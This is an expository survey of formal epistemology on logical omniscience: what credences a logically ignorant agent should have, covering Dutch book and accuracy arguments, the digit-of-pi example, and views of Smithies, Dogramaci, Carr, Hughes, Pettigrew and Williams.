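# What credences should a logically ignorant agent have? Proposals from formal epistemology since 2010

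## Why probability theory demands knowledge of all logic

Formal epistemology is the branch of philosophy that uses mathematics and logic to study knowledge and rational belief. Its best-known theory, Bayesian epistemology, treats belief as a matter of degree and requires those degrees to follow the rules of probability. The theory works well for coins, dice and scientific hypotheses, but anyone who follows its rules exactly is certain of every logical truth, including those no one has proved. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Since about 2010, some have tried to work out what degrees of belief a person ignorant of some logic should have, how a proof or calculation should change them, and when further thinking is worth the effort. In the same period, researchers outside philosophy developed their own theory, logical induction, to address the problem.

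A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow has credence 0.7 in rain. Probabilism is the norm that rational credences obey the axioms of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) gives in this form, with p(A) for the probability of a proposition A:

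1. For any A, p(A) lies between 0 and 1.
2. For any tautology A, p(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

### What follows from the axioms

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned the method of truth tables and has to determine whether Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a tautology. Peirce's Law is a tautology, so probabilism's second axiom alone requires her to have credence 1 in it before she has filled in any of the table. Yet it seems reasonable for her to start unsure and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

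Together, the three axioms also require that credence in a claim never exceed credence in any of its logical consequences. Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B are incompatible, so the third axiom gives p(A or not-B) = p(A) + p(not-B), which cannot exceed 1. Since B and not-B are incompatible and "B or not-B" is a tautology, p(not-B) = 1 − p(B). Substituting this into the sum gives p(A) + 1 − p(B) ≤ 1, so p(A) ≤ p(B).

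Probabilism requires an agent to be at least as confident in a claim as in anything that entails it. This rule is good advice for short inferences. A person who is more confident that Linda is a feminist banker than that she is a banker has made a mistake. But the rule also applies to long proofs. The standard axioms for the natural numbers entail Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares, so probabilism requires anyone certain of the axioms to be certain of the theorem, even if she has never seen a proof and could not produce one. Logical omniscience means being certain of every logical truth and having credences that respect every logical entailment.

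The standard illustration is a remote digit of π. Dogramaci's *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* (2018) uses the claim that the trillionth digit is a 2. A credence of 1/10 in this claim seems perfectly rational, but probabilism permits only 0 or 1. Computers have long since passed the trillionth digit, and the record is now 314 trillion digits (Guinness World Records, *Pi-high computing achievement*, 2026). So suppose that a person who knows what π is and accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic asks whether the quadrillionth decimal digit, about three times as far out as the record, is 7. She may calculate it later, but for now nothing favours one answer over another, and she has credence 1/10 in each of the ten.

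Whether that is a failure of logic or of mathematics depends on the wording of the second axiom, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three versions. The narrowest covers only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic. The middle one covers all logical truths, and the widest covers all necessary truths, including the truth about the digit. The middle version also requires her to be certain of the digit, but indirectly. A finite list of arithmetical axioms suffices for calculating any digit of π, so for exactly one digit d the conditional "if these axioms hold, the quadrillionth digit is d" is a truth of logic. Since she is certain of the axioms, she has to be certain of d. Only the narrowest version allows her to be uncertain of the digit, but it still requires certainty in every tautology, however long.

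### The Dutch book argument

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the first of the two main arguments for this Bayesian norm, which is about betting. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives a simple case. A person has credence 0.51 in some statement and 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and the same for one that returns $1 if it is false. A bookie who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays out exactly $1.

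A Dutch book is a set of bets of this kind that are each acceptable given a person's credences but together lose her money at every world considered. A world here is a way things might be, complete enough to make each statement in question true or false. It is logically possible if it breaks no law of logic. Pettigrew's version of the argument runs as follows.

1. A person with credence p in X ought to pay any price below p × S for a bet that returns S if X is true and nothing if X is false. (A negative S covers the case where she sells the bet.)
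2. Credences are irrational if, by premise 1, they commit her to a series of bets that together lose money at every logically possible world.
3. Credences that break the axioms of probability commit her to such a series, and credences that obey the axioms never do.
4. So rational credences obey the axioms.

Premise 3 is mathematical. Critics have attacked the first two premises, which are philosophical. Pettigrew sets out the argument because it is one of the main reasons for thinking that rationality requires logical omniscience, but he does not endorse it.

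### The accuracy dominance argument

James Joyce's 1998 argument appeals to accuracy rather than money. An inaccuracy measure scores how far credences are from the truth values at a world. The usual example is the Brier score, which counts true as 1 and false as 0 and adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its claim, so a perfect score is 0.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) works through a case with two events, E and F, where E cannot happen without F. One forecaster has credence 0.6 in E and 0.9 in F. A second has 0.95 in E and 0.55 in F, which breaks the rule that an event cannot be more probable than one it entails. The table gives their Brier scores, with a third pair of credences added for comparison.

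| World | 0.6 in E, 0.9 in F | 0.95 in E, 0.55 in F | 0.75 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| E true, F true | 0.17 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| E false, F true | 0.37 | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| E false, F false | 1.17 | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The second forecaster's credences are less accurate than those in the first and third columns in every row. They are therefore accuracy-dominated, which means that some other set of credences is more accurate at every world considered. Neither the first nor the third column dominates the other, because which is more accurate depends on what happens.

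The differences are squared so that a person expects the lowest penalty when she reports the credence she actually has. If her credence in E is 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. With absolute differences, she would expect 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65, so the score would reward her for misreporting. Measures are called strictly proper if, like the squared score, they always lead a person to expect her own credence to be less inaccurate than any alternative. The argument then has the same structure as the one about bets.

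1. Every legitimate inaccuracy measure adds up, claim by claim, the scores from a continuous and strictly proper rule.
2. Credences are irrational if, on every legitimate measure, some other set of credences is more accurate at every logically possible world.
3. For credences that break the axioms of probability there is always such a rival set, and for credences that obey them there never is.
4. So rational credences obey the axioms.

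### The theorem behind both arguments

Each argument's third premise rests on the same fact. For each world, write down the list of truth values, 1s and 0s, that the claims have there. Now take a weighted average of these lists, with weights that are never negative and that sum to 1:

c(X) = Σ λ_w · v_w(X)

Here v_w(X) is the truth value of X at world w, λ_w is the weight on that world, and the sum runs over all the worlds considered. The theorem is that a set of credences avoids both Dutch books and accuracy dominance if and only if some choice of weights produces it. De Finetti proved this for bets and for squared error. Predd and colleagues proved the accuracy part for every continuous strictly proper scoring rule in a 2009 journal article. De Finetti also showed that when the worlds are all the logically possible ones, the weighted averages are exactly the credences that obey the probability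 axioms, which connects the theorem with probabilism.

In the example, the three worlds give the lists (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with the number for E first. Averaging these lists with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 yields the first forecaster's credences. No weights can yield the second forecaster's, because the number for E is no greater than the number for F in each list, and so cannot be greater in a weighted average.

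The theorem holds for a geometrical reason. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the weighted averages of the lists fill a convex region with the lists at its corners. If a person's credences lie outside this region, a flat surface separates them from it. The coefficients of that surface serve as the stakes of a Dutch book, because at those stakes the price exceeds the payout at every corner. If the credences lie inside the region, the payouts of any book, averaged by the weights that yield those credences, equal the fair price, so they cannot all fall short of it.

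For the Brier score, the point in the region nearest to the outlying credences is closer than they are to every corner, because the directions from it to the outlying credences and to any corner form at least a right angle. For the second forecaster, the nearest point is 0.75 in both events, at a squared distance of 0.08, and each row of the table shows an improvement of at least 0.08. Conversely, if f lies in the region and g is at least as accurate as f at every corner, then g is f. The difference between their scores is linear in the truth values, so averaging it with f's weights on the corners shows that g is at least as close to f as f is to itself. Predd and colleagues extend the argument to other measures by replacing squared distance with a generalised distance, the Bregman divergence.

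### The digit of π, scored

This mathematics represents each world only as a list of 1s and 0s, so its results depend on which lists are included and not on what the worlds are like.

The quadrillionth digit of π is the same at every logically possible world where the axioms of arithmetic hold. The ten answers therefore have only one possible list of truth values, a single 1 and nine 0s, and the only weighted average of one list is the list itself. So only one set of credences escapes criticism: 1 in the true answer and 0 in the other nine. The person with credence 1/10 in each answer has a Brier score of (1 − 0.1)² + 9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, while certainty in the true answer scores 0. Because the true answer is the same at every world considered, certainty in it is more accurate than her credences at all of them, and therefore dominates them.

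A Dutch book is just as easy to construct. If the digit is not 7, she loses 9 cents at every world by buying, for 9 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. If it is 7, she loses 89 cents at every world by selling the same bet for 11 cents. A bookie would have to know the digit to choose which side to take.

Unlike her, the forecaster who put 0.95 on E and 0.55 on F can repair his credences as soon as he notices that E requires F. She may understand the whole theorem, and so know that certainty in one of the ten answers dominates her present credences, but still be unable to tell which one. Guessing would not help. Certainty in a wrong answer scores 2, with 1 for the truth she rejected and 1 for the falsehood she accepted. Since she has a 1/10 chance, by her own credences, of picking correctly, she expects a score of 1.80, twice what she has now. Her failing, according to the argument,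 is that she lacks credences she could reach only by luck or by doing the calculation.

### Why the problem came back

Philosophers were working on this problem decades before 2010. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed judging a person's bets by the worlds she has not yet ruled out, her personally possible worlds, instead of the logically possible ones. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), allowed credences below 1 in claims of the form "this hypothesis entails that evidence", so that a scientist could learn them. He called it "absurd" to treat logical ignorance as irrational and empirical ignorance as mere bad luck. In his view, not knowing the least prime above one million (it is 1,000,003) is no worse a failing than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He also reported that most people in the field had tolerated omniscience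 as an idealisation for the sake of a good account of learning from observation. In 2004 Haim Gaifman tied the demands of coherence to a reasoner's limited deductive resources.

Accuracy arguments made that attitude harder to keep. When the case for probabilism rested on bets, a defender of the logically ignorant could say that losing money to a better-informed bookie is a practical misfortune, not a defect in one's beliefs. That reply doesn't work against an argument about distance from the truth, which is a defect in the beliefs themselves if anything is. Choosing a different measure of inaccuracy does not help either, since the theorem of Predd and colleagues covers all the strictly proper ones. Nearly everyone would accept the argument against the second forecaster, but the same steps apply to the person with ten credences of 1/10. Anyone who wants to fault only the forecaster has to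 find a difference between the two cases that the argument leaves out. Pettigrew, who has done much to develop accuracy arguments, looks for that difference in the choice of worlds. Others fault both and hold that ideal rationality requires certainty about the digit.

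## The defence of logical omniscience as an ideal

David Christensen held in *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004) that perfect rationality requires logical omniscience, even though no human being is logically omniscient. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Smithies built on this view to develop a theory of what justifies beliefs about logic.

Smithies thinks that a person who is unsure of any logical truth falls short of perfect rationality, even if nobody could fairly blame her for it. Some Bayesians instead treat logical omniscience as an idealisation of the kind used in science, a false but harmless assumption about rationality. Ecologists sometimes make a similar assumption when they treat the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity, though animals come in whole numbers, because it makes the mathematics easier.

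### Why logic might be special

Nobody thinks that a perfectly rational person would know every fact, because rationality concerns how well people respond to their limited evidence, which can leave anyone ignorant or mistaken. Richard Foley objected in 1993 that if logical omniscience is an ideal that people can approach more or less closely, empirical omniscience seems to be an ideal in the same sense. Smithies therefore has to defend what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis: rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about empirical matters.

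Smithies begins with a demon like Descartes', which controls how things seem to its victim. If the demon makes her see a landscape that is not there, her beliefs about the landscape are false but may be perfectly rational. If it makes contradictions seem true and she believes them for that reason, Smithies thinks it wrong to call her beliefs rational, because the demon has damaged her capacity to reason. Michael Huemer, by contrast, holds that a person has at least some justification for believing whatever seems true to her, in logic as much as in perception. The case also gives only weak support to omniscience, since it involves the crudest errors in logic. Someone could agree that rational people do not accept contradictions and still see nothing wrong with being unsure of a remote digit of π.

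Christensen compares two hikers, Kelly and Cherry, who both know that anyone near a grizzly bear cub is in danger. Kelly also knows that she is near a cub, but she fails to put the two facts together and conclude that she is in danger. Cherry does not conclude that Kelly is in danger either, because she does not know that Kelly is near a cub. Kelly has reasoned badly, while Cherry merely lacks information. Christensen sees Kelly's lapse as one of many failures to respect logical relations, such as believing a conjunction more strongly than one of its parts. Eliminating all such failures would, in the limit, make a person logically omniscient, but it would not supply missing facts such as the cub's location.

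The inference from Kelly's case to the limiting case has some force because long proofs consist of short steps. Dogramaci notes in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) that, at least in first-order logic, every consequence of a set of premises follows by a chain of steps as simple as the one Kelly missed. For the digit of π, that chain is the whole calculation. If missing a step that simple is always a failure of rationality, then anyone who is not logically omniscient has failed somewhere.

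### From logical facts to a requirement of certainty

Smithies explains the Asymmetry Thesis by a difference in the source of justification. His argument concerns propositional justification, which is having good support for a belief, whether or not one holds it. Doxastic justification also requires holding the belief on the basis of that support.

1. Rationality requires a person to believe something just when she has sufficient propositional justification for believing it.
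2. Every logical truth is itself a source of propositional justification for believing it, whether or not anyone has had the experience of proving or understanding it.
3. This justification leaves no room for doubt, and no other evidence can defeat it.
4. So everyone has propositional justification for being certain of every logical truth.
5. So rationality requires certainty in every logical truth.

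Justification for empirical beliefs, by contrast, comes from experience, which can mislead a person through no fault in her reasoning.

Smithies adopts premise 1 as a working assumption. He defends premises 2 and 3 by arguing that they explain the Asymmetry Thesis. The rival view, that all justification comes from experience, does not explain it, because a logical truth need not seem true to anyone. But the thesis already includes the demand for omniscience, and someone who doubts that demand does not need to explain it. The defence therefore depends mostly on the demon and on Kelly.

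Smithies restricts the argument to logic, though he expects it to extend to arithmetic and other subjects knowable without observation. The restricted argument still applies to the person who asks about the digit of π, because the true answer follows by logic alone from axioms she accepts. By premise 2, she already has all the support she needs for that inference.

The agent does lack a way of using that support. Smithies compares her to someone looking at a hen with 48 speckles. The viewer's visual experience may represent exactly 48, and so support the belief that there are 48. But the way she would form that belief could as easily have led her to 47 or 49, so the belief would not be doxastically justified. Someone who guessed the digit correctly would be in the same position. On this account, calculating the digit lets the agent believe the answer because of support she already had, without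 adding to that support.

### A standard that nobody meets

One objection is that people cannot have an obligation they are unable to fulfil. There are infinitely many logical truths, of unlimited complexity, and no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is one. Smithies replies that people can be irrational without being able to help it. Patients with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and their inability to think otherwise does not make the belief rational. He also distinguishes two senses of "ought". In a thin sense, jugglers ought to keep their balls in the air however clumsy they are, an example he takes from Richard Feldman. In a thick sense, which is tied to praise and blame, people ought to do something only if they can. Smithies holds that logical omniscience is an obligation only in the thin sense.

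Defenders hold that a standard can be legitimate even if it exceeds everyone's powers, not just a patient's. They support this claim with ideals from other fields, and Christensen's example is chess. Garry Kasparov is a superb player, but he falls short of ideal chess, as every human does. Christensen writes that in epistemology too, "we need not grade on effort".

Everyday judgements of rationality are more lenient than the ideal. In a 2007 paper Christensen imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. He would still be foolish, he thinks, to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. Smithies agrees that ordinary standards forbid the bet, though ideal standards require it. To explain how both standards can be right, he uses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would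 shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might lash out with his racket, so it is reasonable for him to leave the court instead. On Smithies's account, ordinary standards require the option that ranks highest by the ideal standard among those a person can take on the basis of good enough reasoning.

### Perfect rationality without unlimited powers

Dogramaci's central objection is that "ideal" has two meanings. Smithies and Christensen use it for a reasoner who never breaks a norm of rationality, but omniscience requires a reasoner with unlimited memory, speed and computing power. Dogramaci sees no reason why someone who broke no norm would have these powers. There would have to be a norm such as "calculate faster", which is a norm for fast calculators rather than for rational people. He compares omniscience to the ideal of counting the jellybeans in every jar quickly and exactly,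 which nobody ought to pursue. He gives no further argument and appeals to his readers' grasp of the concept of rationality. His distinction also limits how much support defenders can draw from Pettigrew, who concludes that omniscience binds reasoners with no limits on computing or storage, which leaves open what a faultless human being would believe.

Kelly's mistake still needs an explanation, and Dogramaci offers one that does not generalise to all of logic. Drawing on Gilbert Harman's advice against cluttering the mind, he holds that a person must believe a consequence of what she knows if it is simple or she recognises it, and if she is, or ought to be, interested in it. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and she could work it out in one easy step. This requirement does not extend to Fermat's Last Theorem for most people, because they have no interest in it and no easy way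 to derive it.

The digit is a harder case for Dogramaci because the person asking about it is interested in the answer. Only the difficulty of the calculation can excuse her, and a defender of omniscience can point out that each step is simple. If her interest in the digit makes her interested in each step towards it, then she ought always to take the next step, and she breaks Dogramaci's own rule wherever she stops. He could reply that steps take time and effort, and that she does nothing wrong if she has sensibly decided not to spend them. That is plausible, but the question then becomes when to go on thinking, which Kelly's example does not settle.

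Dogramaci responds to the chess comparison that a player has to move when her turn comes, whereas a believer can decline to form any attitude. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) suggests a reply. It reports that theorists of ideal rationality generally accept that an idealised believer with any attitude at all towards Lagrange's theorem has to be certain of it. This requirement does not oblige anyone to form attitudes towards theorems, but it does apply to the person with credence 1/10 in each digit, because she already has attitudes about the digit.

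Premise 1 of Smithies's argument can be repaired in a similar way. Dogramaci objects that justification often permits people to believe something without obliging them to. Someone walking down a street is entitled to many beliefs about it but need form hardly any of them. A defender can grant this and claim only that any attitude a person takes should be one she has justification for. If the support for the true digit justifies only certainty, a credence of 1/10 still fails this weaker requirement.

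That leaves premise 2, and it is hard to see how a theorem's truth alone could support belief in it for someone with no inkling of a proof. Dogramaci does not try to settle the matter, which he thinks is partly about how to define "propositional justification". In chess, the position on the board determines which moves are best, whoever is playing. The comparison does not help here, because only someone who already accepts premise 2 will think that the logical facts likewise determine what is rational for every thinker. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, gives a different argument against omniscience, which starts from evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty.

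### What ideal norms are for

One objection is that, even if ideal rationality includes omniscience, a standard that everyone fails may seem pointless because it does not separate careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists. Carr replies that ideal and everyday standards rank a person's options on the same scale but hold different things fixed. Ideal norms hold none of a person's mental limits fixed, while everyday norms hold some. For example, a library patron ought to return her books by six o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the library's rules.

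Carr defends the study of ideal rationality on the ground that all less demanding standards depend on convention or context. She needs such a defence because we may be able to compare imperfect reasoners without describing an ideal one, just as, in Amartya Sen's example, a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the highest in the world. People can trust one another's testimony only if they share standards of reasoning. Because their minds are limited, those standards can include only a few of the infinitely many valid rules of inference, and different selections would have served equally well. For example, someone who infers Lagrange's theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic is following a valid rule, but most people would call her irrational. An ideal reasoner could adopt every valid rule, so no one would have to choose among them. Carr also finds no principled line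 between limits that excuse people, such as imperfect memory, and limits that do not, such as bias.

Hughes (2024), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, rejects the appeal to convention. He thinks a person should believe something only if she can do so in a reliably accurate way, and should otherwise suspend judgement. Most people would be irrational to infer Lagrange's theorem in a single step, because they would be guessing. The same inference would be rational for someone who could reliably see that the theorem follows, regardless of convention.

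Hughes also denies that people who suspend judgement on a hard theorem are any less rational than a mind that proves it without effort. He compares them to a patient with bad eyesight who declines to say how many fingers the optician is holding up. This directly challenges Smithies, who holds that every gap in logical knowledge departs from the ideal.

Hughes has his own difficulty with the word "can". He could easily look up the population of Canada, and a taxi driver on a busy roundabout could work out 9 × 12 if he pulled over. Hughes does not want to say that rationality requires either of them to do so, so he disregards the situations in which they would. He admits that he does not know why it is legitimate to disregard some situations and not others, and he proposes to rely on prior judgements about who is being rational. Until Hughes can explain the difference, Carr can maintain that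 only context or convention settles which limits count.

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that anyone who wants robust norms has to check whether the central results of idealised epistemology also hold in other settings. It adds that we need the frameworks of non-ideal epistemology to capture the fundamental nature of epistemic norms. Logical omniscience would have trouble passing such a check, because it seems wrong for limited reasoners.

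### The verdict on the digit

On Smithies's view, the person with credence 1/10 in each answer should ideally be certain of the true one, but her credences can still be reasonable by ordinary standards. He discusses a similar case, in which a person has a list of 50 theorems and 50 logical falsehoods so complicated that she can do no better than chance at telling them apart. It is reasonable for her to have a credence of 0.5 in each, even though higher credences in the theorems would be nearer the ideal. He concludes that a person gets closer to ideal rationality by reasoning better, not by having credences that happen to be nearer the ideal ones.

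In the digit example, suppose the agent raises her credence in the true answer to 0.2 on a hunch and divides the other 0.8 equally among the remaining nine digits. Her credences become more accurate, with her Brier score improving from 0.90 to about 0.71, but she becomes less rational. If she later calculates the digit and checks her work, by ordinary standards she should be highly confident but not certain, as with the bet on the proof.

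It is less clear that Smithies is entitled to approve of her credence of 1/10. *Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification* identifies a problem for accounts on which ideal rationality determines what people have propositional justification for. If doxastic justification requires propositional justification, as most philosophers think, these accounts imply that some plausible attitudes are unjustified. Her credence looks like one of them, because no ideally rational person would have it. Smithies can still call it reasonable by ordinary standards, but must then explain why without appealing to propositional justification.

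His ordinary standards don't explain the number either. The best credences she can reach by good enough reasoning meet these standards, and 1/10 in each answer seems to qualify. But he gives no rule that yields 1/10, or that excludes a credence of 1/2 in the answer 7 and 1/18 in each of the others.

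## Coherence over the possibilities a person has not ruled out

On another approach, the person who asks about the digit is not making any mistake. In his 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, Hacking observed that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can fully comply with probability theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He proposed judging such a person by the worlds she has not yet ruled out. Pettigrew extends this idea from bets to accuracy and builds a general theory of credence on it.

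### Which worlds count

The standard arguments for probabilism rely on the principle that it is irrational to choose one option when another is better at every world considered. Pettigrew asks which worlds should be considered. Considering only the actual world would be a mistake, because the rational choice would then always be the one that turned out best, and it would be irrational to carry an umbrella on a day that happened to stay dry.

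Suppose instead that we count every metaphysically possible world, meaning every way things could really have been. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no such world where Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not. But a person who has never heard of the name change cannot rule out that combination, and Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to call her irrational for leaving it open.

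He takes the same view of logic. The axioms of arithmetic entail that there are infinitely many primes, but someone who has not reasoned long enough to discover this may not have ruled out a world where the axioms are true and there are only finitely many. For Pettigrew, being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective. An option may look reasonable from that perspective even if it is worse than another at every logically possible world, but not if it is worse at every world the person has left open.

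A world is personally possible for someone at a given time if she has not yet ruled it out by observation, testimony, reasoning or any other mental activity. Seeing a goat in front of her rules out the worlds with no goat there, and completing the truth table for Peirce's Law rules out the worlds where the law is false. Hearing that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out the worlds where England won, but only if she has already learned that at most one team can win and that South Africa and England are different teams.

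Pettigrew needs to assume very little about these worlds. At any time, a person has a set of personally possible worlds and a set of claims in which she has credences, and each claim is either true or false at each world. "A and B" can be false at a world where A and B are both true. There may also be sets of worlds for which she has no credence in a claim true at exactly those worlds, so she can rule out worlds by learning something in which she had no credence. Pettigrew takes no position on what impossible worlds are. He also avoids defining personal possibility as consistency with what someone believes or knows, because some philosophers doubt that people have such all-or-nothing states in addition to their credences.

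### Three sentences

The theorem about weighted averages supports Personal Probabilism when it is applied to the personally possible worlds instead of the logically possible ones. Personal Probabilism is the norm that a person's credences should be a weighted average of the truth-value assignments at her personally possible worlds. The argument about bets also supports this norm when the same substitution is made.

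Pettigrew illustrates the norm with a person who has credences in only three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but she knows of no connection among the three. She therefore has eight personally possible worlds, one for each way of making the sentences true or false.

At this stage the norm permits any credences. Suppose her credences in A, B and C are a, b and c. We can weight each world as if the sentences were independent, so the world where A and B are true and C is false gets weight a × b × (1 − c). These weights sum to 1, and averaging the sentences' truth values with them gives back her credences. So she may have credence 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C, although A entails C.

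Now she learns that C is "A or B". This rules out four worlds and leaves those with the truth values (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). If their weights are p, q, r and s, her credences have to satisfy:

c(A) = p + q

c(B) = p + r

c(C) = p + q + r

Since no weight is negative, her credence in C must be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B. It also cannot exceed their sum, because that equals c(C) + p. The only other restriction is that each credence lie between 0 and 1. Any credences that meet these restrictions can be obtained by setting p = c(A) + c(B) − c(C), q = c(C) − c(B), r = c(C) − c(A) and s = 1 − c(C).

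Her credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 break the rule. The nearest credences that obey it are 7/15 (about 0.467) in each sentence. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) for both sets.

| A | B | C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.467 in each | Open after she learns what C is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.860 | 0.853 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.660 | 0.787 | no |
| true | false | true | 0.860 | 0.787 | yes |
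| true | false | false | 0.660 | 0.720 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.860 | 0.787 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.660 | 0.720 | no |
| false | false | true | 0.860 | 0.720 | no |
| false | false | false | 0.660 | 0.653 | yes |

The credences of 0.467 are more accurate than her original ones at all four worlds that remain open, so they dominate the original ones there. They do not dominate over all eight worlds, because they are less accurate at the three where C is false even though A or B is true. By the theorem, no other credences could dominate hers over all eight either. Her credences were therefore permissible until she learned what C was.

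Later she learns that A and B exclude each other. This rules out the world at which both are true, so p = 0 and her credence in C must equal the sum of her credences in A and B. Credences of 0.467 in each sentence are no longer permissible. At each of the three remaining worlds, they score about 0.073 worse than credences of 0.311 in A, 0.311 in B and 0.622 in C. Personal Probabilism does not determine how she should revise her old credences. Pettigrew has a separate norm for that.

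The ordinary rules of probability thus start to apply to a person as she learns the logical facts behind them. Suppose Pettigrew's logic student has a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations of truth values for p and q. Before she starts on the truth table, she may have any credence in Peirce's Law. Each row in which the law comes out true rules out the world where that row's combination holds and the law is false. Her credence in the law must therefore be at least 1/4 after one row, 1/2 after two and 3/4 after three, and must be 1 when she has finished.

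### What the norm permits about the digit

The person who asks about the quadrillionth digit of π has ten personally possible worlds, if we consider only the ten possible answers and assume she knows that exactly one is true. Certainty in the true answer no longer dominates her credences of 1/10, because it scores 2 at each of the nine worlds where another answer is true, while her credences score 0.90 at all ten worlds.

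But any ten credences that sum to 1 are a weighted average over these worlds. The norm allows her to have credence 1/2 in the answer 7 and 1/18 in each of the others, or even to be certain that the digit is 7 without calculating anything. If the only claim she considers is that the digit is 7, any credence from 0 to 1 satisfies the norm. Personal Probabilism therefore implies that she is not irrational, but it doesn't explain why 1/10 is a better credence than 1/2. To explain that, Pettigrew would need a further norm, such as a principle of indifference, which requires people to divide their credence equally among possibilities they have no reason to distinguish. The norm also doesn't require her to calculate the digit. For Pettigrew, whether she should depends on whether the result is worth the effort.

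### Doubt about which logic is correct

Williams (2017), in *Rational Illogicality*, defends a similar norm for people who are unsure which logic is correct. His example uses the liar sentence L, "L is not true". Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, by which either L or not-L holds. But both options lead to a contradiction, because if L holds then it is not true, and if it does not hold then what it states is the case. Ada gives up the law and rejects "L or not-L", while Beth keeps the law and denies that L is true exactly when L. A listener who finds both positions plausible, and is sure that one of them is right, has credence 0.5 in "L or not-L".

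Ada and Beth both think he is irrational, since Ada thinks the rational credence is 0 and Beth thinks it is 1. If he trusts that one of them is right about what rationality requires, he has to agree that his own credence is irrational. Williams finds this implausible. If Ada and Beth disagreed about whether their friend Valentin was in the kitchen, one of them would be right, and a credence of 0 or 1 would be the most accurate. But nobody would conclude that a credence of 0.5 was irrational, because norms of rationality are supposed to guide people who do not know the facts. Williams thinks they should also guide people who do not know the logical facts.

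He therefore faults a person's credences only if some alternative is more accurate at every world she has not ruled out. He calls these worlds doxastically possible and the resulting norm doxastic probabilism. It requires credences to be a weighted average of the truth values at doxastically possible worlds. The listener has not ruled out a world where Ada is right or a world where Beth is right, so he may have a credence of 0.5.

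Williams's mathematics is nearly the same as Pettigrew's, though Williams allows truth values between true and false. In Williams's main case, the listener can know exactly what follows from what in each logic and still not know which logic is correct. Pettigrew is mainly concerned with people who are sure that classical logic is correct but do not know everything that follows in it, such as the person with the digit of π.

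Williams argues that doxastic probabilism does better than a simpler norm, which would require people to respect only the logical facts they recognise. His example uses modus ponens, the rule that C follows from A and "if A then C", to which Vann McGee proposed counterexamples in 1985. Sally has followed the debate and is 80% confident that the rule is valid. She is certain of A and becomes certain that if A then C, but keeps a credence of 0.5 in C. This seems irrational, but the simpler norm does not apply because Sally is not confident enough in modus ponens to count as recognising its validity. Doxastic probabilism requires her credence in C to be at least 0.8, because the worlds that obey modus ponens have a total weight of 0.8 and C is true at all of them that carry any weight.

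### Whether the norm can be broken

Dogramaci objects that doxastic probabilism requires nothing of anyone. Williams leaves "doxastically possible" undefined and connects it only with what might be the case for the person. A student who is certain that he is thinking but unsure whether he exists can then defend himself by pointing out that, for him, it might be that he does not exist.

Dogramaci's other example is someone who gives rain tomorrow a chance of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" only 3/4. She breaks the norm if she thinks it can't both rain and snow. But Dogramaci would always prefer to interpret her as thinking it might do both. He holds that it is never correct to call people irrational when we could instead attribute one more open possibility to them without any other drawback. He admits he has no argument for this principle.

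His objection is harder to dismiss because "credence" is a theoretical term, as Schwarz stresses in *Logical omniscience*. We observe people admitting that they do not know the 12th digit of π, or complaining about their change because they have miscounted it, and we attribute credences to them to explain this behaviour. If we attribute open possibilities on the same basis, we may always be able to choose possibilities that fit the credences.

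Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused two claims: that there is no logical truth everybody has to be certain of, and that there is no logical truth a given person has to be certain of. The first may be true, but it does not imply the second. Pettigrew has often taught and derived the formula (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), and so has ruled out every world at which it is false. Normally a derivation also makes him certain of its conclusion, but ruling out worlds and becoming certain are separate processes. If the second malfunctioned and left him with a credence of 0.5 in the formula, he would break the norm.

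The reply succeeds if some fact independent of a person's credences determines which worlds she has ruled out. Pettigrew can appeal to her history, because he defines personal possibility by what her thinking has excluded, and whether she has worked through a derivation is a fact about that history.

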